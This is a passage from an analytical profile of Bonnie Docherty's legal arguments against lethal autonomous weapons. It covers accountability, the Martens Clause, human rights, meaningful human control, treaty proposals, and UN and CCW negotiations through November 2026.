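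The survivors could also try to sue the government, but it also has immunities. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. American courts barred the victims' heirs from suing either the government or the maker of the ship's air-defence weapon. A human crew had fired on the airliner, so this part of the gap already exists for ordinary weapons. Autonomy adds a gap in criminal law, because a court can try a soldier who murders civilians even if the commander knew nothing, but it cannot try a machine.

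Schmitt and Thurnher replied that a human can be responsible for a weapon without controlling each attack. Docherty had partly agreed in 2012, when she wrote that command responsibility would probably apply to a commander who knew of the danger to civilians and recklessly deployed the weapon anyway. In 2015 she described a wider accountability gap, arguing that the doctrine could never apply because a robot cannot commit the underlying crime.

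Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, objected that it would be wrong to give up weapons that might reduce battlefield harm merely so that there is always a human to blame. Docherty answered that accountability also has practical value because the threat of punishment deters future crimes. She added that international law requires states to prosecute war crimes and gives victims a right to a remedy.

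Other scholars would hold the state responsible for the harm. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 making states liable for serious violations under a new body of law that she called "war torts". Docherty accepted that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy. She also considered a scheme to pay victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for people injured by vaccines. She doubted that many governments would agree to one, and argued that compensation alone does not condemn an offender or recognise that someone has wronged the victim.

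Her reply explains why money is not enough, but it does not show that only a ban could close the gap. In *Making the Case*, she suggested that a ban treaty could make anyone who broke it responsible for what the weapon then did. A treaty that allowed some autonomous weapons could impose the same liability on anyone who deployed them outside its limits. Governments could therefore use either kind of treaty to narrow the gap that existing law leaves.

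### Humanity and public conscience

Docherty would object to letting a machine select people to kill even if engineers solved the targeting problems and governments settled who is liable. She found a legal basis for this objection in the Martens Clause, the subject of *Heed the Call* (2018). She was its lead author, as she wrote in an article for Human Rights Watch (2018).

The clause takes its name from Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. In cases that no treaty covers, its modern form protects civilians and combatants through established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Docherty argued that it applies to autonomous weapons because existing law covers them only in general terms.

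Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Docherty objected that this would make the words about humanity and conscience redundant. On the broadest reading, a weapon that offends either standard is unlawful for that reason alone. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, that judges should use the two standards to interpret other rules when those rules are in doubt. Docherty claimed that the clause at least obliges governments to consider morality when they assess a new weapon, which does not depend on the broadest reading. She pointed out that the clause's language had helped bring about the ban on blinding lasers.

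She argues that the principles of humanity require people to treat others humanely and to respect their lives and dignity. A machine feels no compassion and cannot understand what it means for someone to die. It would select its victims by applying an algorithm to data, and so treat them as objects. Better sensors would not resolve this objection, which applies to the killing of soldiers as well as civilians.

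She used surveys, expert statements and government positions as evidence of public conscience. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 55 percent opposed the trend towards autonomous weapons, as did 73 percent of the active-duty military personnel who took part. In a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, 56 percent opposed developing and using them. By July 2018, 26 governments supported a ban.

Critics whom Docherty quoted in *Making the Case* called the clause a failsafe for rare gaps in the law. They thought it very unlikely that a weapon could satisfy every other rule and still violate the clause. She replied that the clause exists for unforeseen technologies like autonomous weapons.

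The evidence on conscience is weaker than the argument about dignity. Majorities of 55 and 56 percent are modest, and Docherty warned that a question's wording can influence the answers. Government support can also mean little in practice. Her 2018 article, for example, lists China among both the supporters of a ban and the countries working to develop the weapons. The dignity argument does not depend on polls, but opponents can reply that a shell or a landmine doesn't understand its victims either. Docherty, however, objects to letting a machine choose the victim, a choice the gunner who aims a shell still makes.

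### Human rights beyond the battlefield

Police forces could use autonomous weapons too, and humanitarian law does not govern ordinary policing. Human Rights Watch and the clinic examined the human rights problems in 2014 and returned to them in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

Outside war, the right to life permits lethal force only if it is necessary, proportionate to the threat and a last resort. A police officer can often talk a frightened or angry person into giving up a weapon. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that a machine could not do this reliably, and that its presence might make the person act in ways the software would classify as threatening.

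Protests are harder still to judge, because peaceful marchers may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a few violent people do not make a whole crowd violent. Fear of the machines could also keep people at home, which would weaken the right to peaceful assembly even if the machines never fired. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. It took a more qualified position on the right to life, saying that governments should not develop or use such weapons unless they can show that the use would respect that right.

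The two organisations added privacy, because training and running an AI weapon would probably require mass surveillance, and non-discrimination, because biased data could lead a system to misjudge people of colour or people with disabilities. They restated the accountability gap as a breach of the right to a remedy, and argued that a weapon that reduces people to data points violates human dignity. The points about privacy and bias apply mainly to AI systems that identify people and have little bearing on a missile that homes in on a radar.

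Some of the evidence comes from software that armies already use to suggest targets, although a human still approves each attack. Mobile phone data, for example, cannot show exactly where a phone is or prove who is carrying it. American forces had similar trouble in 2003, when they tried to kill Iraqi leaders by tracking their satellite phones.

The two organisations acknowledged that human soldiers and police officers also violate rights, sometimes terribly. They answered that people can respect the rights of others and understand the consequences when they do not. That is a reason to keep people responsible for the use of force, but it does not show whether people or machines would kill fewer bystanders.

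### Would a ban work?

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman argued that a ban would fail and that the laws of war could govern the weapons instead. They preferred that governments gradually develop shared expectations about proper use, whether or not these became binding. Other critics relied on the legal reviews that governments are supposed to carry out before adopting a new weapon.

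Docherty replied that voluntary standards would not restrain a government under the pressure of war. Fewer than 30 countries were known to have a review process in 2016, and she knew of no published case of a weapon failing its review. She also argued that a ban would be easier to enforce than limits, because inspectors and campaigners would not have to ask whether each use met them. Opponents had called the bans on landmines and cluster munitions unrealistic as well, but governments adopted both.

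This reply is weakest on enforcement. An inspector can count cluster munitions, but autonomy may be a software setting. *Losing Humanity* itself described a South Korean sentry gun that needed a human command to fire but also, according to an engineering journal, had an automatic mode. An inspector could not tell by looking at the gun which mode its owners would use in a war.

Docherty has moved some way towards her critics on regulation. In 2016 she rejected rules that would permit fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions. By 2018 she supported a treaty that would require meaningful human control. In *Banning ‘Killer Robots’* (2018), she called this demand "effectively the same" as a ban on weapons without such control. In 2025 Human Rights Watch and the clinic proposed banning systems that lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulating the rest.

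### The forecast and what followed

In 2012 Docherty cited experts who thought fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. The British Ministry of Defence had estimated in 2011 that fully autonomous swarms could be available by 2025.

Reports of battlefield use came well before 2032. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones and other weapons had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before. These included the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating without that link. In Ukraine, some drones use onboard software to finish an attack after jamming cuts the operator's signal, usually against a target a person has already chosen.

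Whether the forecast was too slow depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. In 2012 Docherty classed Israel's Harpy, which patrols an area and destroys the radars it detects, as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons. Under the broader definition that Human Rights Watch uses now, the Harpy was already an autonomous weapons system. In 2012 she worried most about a weapon that would pick out people in an inhabited place without effective human supervision. The use of such a weapon is much harder to confirm, because investigators may be able to identify a drone's model from its wreckage but not whether a person or the software chose the target.

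## What rules has she asked governments to adopt, and what have they agreed?

In 2012 Docherty wanted a treaty to "absolutely prohibit" fully autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (2012). By the end of 2019 she was promoting a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic prepared this proposal for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), which campaigners first distributed in November 2019. In a companion question-and-answer paper, Docherty (2020) called the proposal a starting point and left the final wording to negotiators.

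She gave her fullest explanation in Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020). She was its lead writer, and four students, Alev Erhan, Ayako Fujihara, Daniel Moubayed and Shaiba Rather, contributed significantly.

### The proposed treaty

The treaty would cover all autonomous weapons systems and begins with a general duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". This duty concerns what people do rather than particular machines, so it would still apply to technology the negotiators had not foreseen and could close loopholes in the more detailed rules. Humanitarian law and human rights law both use the term "use of force", so the duty would bind police forces as well as armies. It could also cover software that armies use at earlier stages of choosing a target.

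Docherty also proposed two bans, both of which extend to development and production. The first covers weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, such as a complex system whose machine-learning algorithms would have unpredictable or inexplicable effects. The second covers weapons that target people, which would use data such as weight, heat or sound to recognise them. She based the second ban on her arguments about dignity and biased data, and added that programmers could deliberately set such weapons to pick out people by age, gender or race.

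Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but countries would have positive obligations, which are duties to act. A country using such a weapon would have to make sure that people kept meaningful control over it. A system that shoots down incoming missiles would probably belong in this group.

The new proposal is less strict than the 2012 demand on some weapons and stricter on others. A weapon that attacks radars without a human choosing each one could be lawful if its users kept it within tight limits. The 2012 ban did not cover weapons whose supervisors had time to override them, but the new treaty would regulate those weapons and ban them if they targeted people.

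### When is control meaningful?

Docherty breaks meaningful human control into components for the operator, the machine and the mission. Operators should understand their surroundings and how the weapon works, including what it might identify as a target, and should have enough time to think. The machine should be predictable and reliable, pass on relevant information, and allow a person to intervene after activation. The mission should have limits on its duration, area and types of target, and on the time between a person's legal assessment and the attack.

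For a drone that hunts tanks, this might mean an operator who knows what the software could mistake for a tank, can call the drone off, and has confined it to one valley for half an hour. Docherty wrote that no single component would be enough to make control meaningful.

In 2025 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts asked governments whether indirect control, exercised before a weapon selects its target, could sometimes be enough. Human Rights Watch (2025) answered that the law need not require absolute control, but that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before". A kill switch does little good if the operator has no time to use it, and limits set long ago may no longer suit the place where the weapon is operating.

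The campaign considers "control" stronger and broader than "judgment" or "intervention", which a few governments prefer, and it added "meaningful" to exclude superficial control. But the proposal sets no numerical limits on time or area, so two governments could accept the phrase and still disagree about a drone that searches for targets all day. Inspectors would also have to check each use of a regulated weapon against its limits, a difficulty Docherty had earlier wanted to avoid through a complete ban.

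### What the proposal borrows

Docherty argued in 2020 that negotiators could adapt rules they had already accepted elsewhere. She was responding to some governments' suggestion that a treaty would be very hard to write because the technology was new.

She took the structure from Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties protecting civilians in war. Article 48 states the general rule of distinction. Article 51 develops that rule into a ban on indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 develops it into a duty to take precautions.

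Her closest model for the ban on weapons without human control was the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits mines that explode when a person comes near, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. The comparison fits because an autonomous weapon also strikes when its sensors register something, without anyone choosing that particular target. The landmine test is much easier to apply, though, since it depends only on who sets off the explosion. Docherty also cited the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which governments adopted partly because nobody can control where the wind carries a poison or a germ.

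Her precedents for protecting dignity are less direct. The cluster munitions convention recognises the dignity of victims, and both that convention and the nuclear ban treaty forbid discrimination in helping them. These provisions concern care for the injured rather than the choice of targets. Docherty relied more on human rights law here. She also drew on a Harvard study of 36 sets of principles for artificial intelligence, 64 percent of which include human control of technology. These principles are not binding law and are evidence only that the idea is widely accepted.

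Another worry was that a ban would hold back civilian technology. Docherty pointed out that surgeons still use lasers to correct eyesight despite the ban on blinding laser weapons, but acknowledged that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon. Separating permitted from forbidden uses is harder with autonomy, because the same software might help a soldier find a tank or let a drone attack one by itself.

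### Why she wanted to leave the CCW

Human Rights Watch (2021) named two alternatives to the CCW: an independent process, like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, or one set up by the UN General Assembly. Docherty made the full case for an alternative in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which she wrote and edited with major contributions from seven students.

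Much of her evidence came from recent meetings. At a CCW review conference in December 2021, most governments called for a binding agreement. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, and the group lost two of its five days. In July Russia and India interrupted a campaigner's comments on a draft report to argue that outside organisations had no right to comment, but the chair let the speaker continue.

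Docherty wanted a process open only to governments that shared the aim of a treaty, with majority voting, a deadline, and room for smaller countries and campaigners. The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons had each taken between seven and 15 months from the start of the process to adoption. In all three cases, negotiators could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Only the nuclear negotiations came to a vote. One government voted against that treaty, and under a consensus rule its vote would have blocked adoption.

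She acknowledged that the General Assembly route lets governments exclude campaigners and the ICRC, as they did in 2017 when they finished the nuclear treaty in closed meetings.

Some governments privately feared that leaving the CCW would look like bad faith after they had pressed for progress there. Docherty replied that the goal mattered more than the forum and that outside talks need not stop work in Geneva. She answered doubts about the standing of a treaty made outside the United Nations by pointing out that 164 countries had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, compared with 126 for the CCW. Common Dreams (2022) quoted her warning that developers would use any delay to improve their weapons and make them commercially viable.

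The CCW's strength is that the major military powers take part. Docherty answered that they could also join an outside process, provided they accepted its aim and gave up their veto. If they stayed away, she expected the treaty to influence them by stigmatising weapons without human control.

### New York, and back to Geneva

The General Assembly took up part of this idea. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution that created a forum to discuss autonomous weapons, while three voted against and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The forum met in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Docherty delivered the organisation's statement on legal considerations on the first day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*. She was also there to present *A Hazard to Human Rights*, of which she was lead author. In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's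 *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), she predicted that governments would use the weapons in law enforcement and border control as well as war.

Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that more than 120 countries by then supported calls to negotiate a treaty. A majority that large could have opened negotiations through the General Assembly, as 123 countries did for nuclear weapons in 2016. Instead, a General Assembly resolution that autumn called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2025).

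The CCW's experts were working from a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had first circulated in 2024 and kept revising. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told him that the draft's prohibitions mostly repeated existing humanitarian law. It asked for two more prohibitions, on systems that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft required human judgment and control but did not make clear that a weapon without them would be illegal. Human Rights Watch also wanted the chair to restore a deleted passage requiring that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Others at the consultation also regretted its removal, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks.

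In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) reported that the number passed 70 during a session in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

When Docherty addressed the experts on 1 September 2026, the passage on predictability was back in the draft, and she mainly tried to protect what the draft already contained. Her list of provisions to keep, published by Human Rights Watch, included a responsible chain of command; limits on time, area and types of target; a rule that only a human may change the weapon's targets or mission; and a way to deactivate the weapon. She wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The draft still lacked references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but she said these changes "can wait for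 negotiations".

This was a sensible tactic because any government could use a new demand as a reason to reopen the whole text. But it was also risky, because negotiations under the CCW would need consensus too, and a government that opposed the ban on targeting people when it was discussed in September could block it again later.

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts adopted their report by consensus late on 4 September, after three years of work. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text dropped:

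- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- international law other than humanitarian law, including the human rights law that governs policing;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Docherty had asked the experts three days earlier to keep the language on predictability and the wider reference to international law. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute. In den Bosch called the result "monumental", and his summary suggests that some of what was lost remained in another form. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he told governments that the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons'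 use and expected effects. That is looser than a duty to make the effects predictable and traceable, but later negotiators can build on it.

Human Rights Watch criticized the text but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiating. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries wanted binding rules.

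The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States had preferred voluntary standards for years, and in 2022 it led a group of six states that proposed principles and best practices. It also argued, along with Russia and India, that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that existing humanitarian law applies in full, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep the weapons under human control.

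The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Governments gave themselves two more years to develop an agreement and left open whether it would be legally binding. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a handful of words. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chair, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the legal advocacy group Lex International, said that governments were "pushing the can down the road", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In a blog post of 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

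The decision sets a deadline, one of the conditions Docherty listed in 2022, but only for developing a text whose legal force is undecided. The parties still decide by consensus, and they still disagree on whether new law is needed.

Those who want to keep the talks in the CCW can point to the September text, in which governments building these weapons accepted in writing that human control and judgment are necessary. The United Kingdom called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and China said it supported developing rules there. Russia called talks anywhere else counterproductive, but it also has a veto in the CCW. Farge reported that some observers and former military officials now say governments should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.

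The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions show that such a process can produce a strong treaty quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it would restrain the countries that matter most here. Docherty noted in 2022 that nobody had reported any party to the cluster munitions convention using the weapon since the convention's adoption, but countries outside it still use the weapon, as in the war in Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel could bind its members to clear rules by a fixed date, but its effect on those three countries would depend on stigma.
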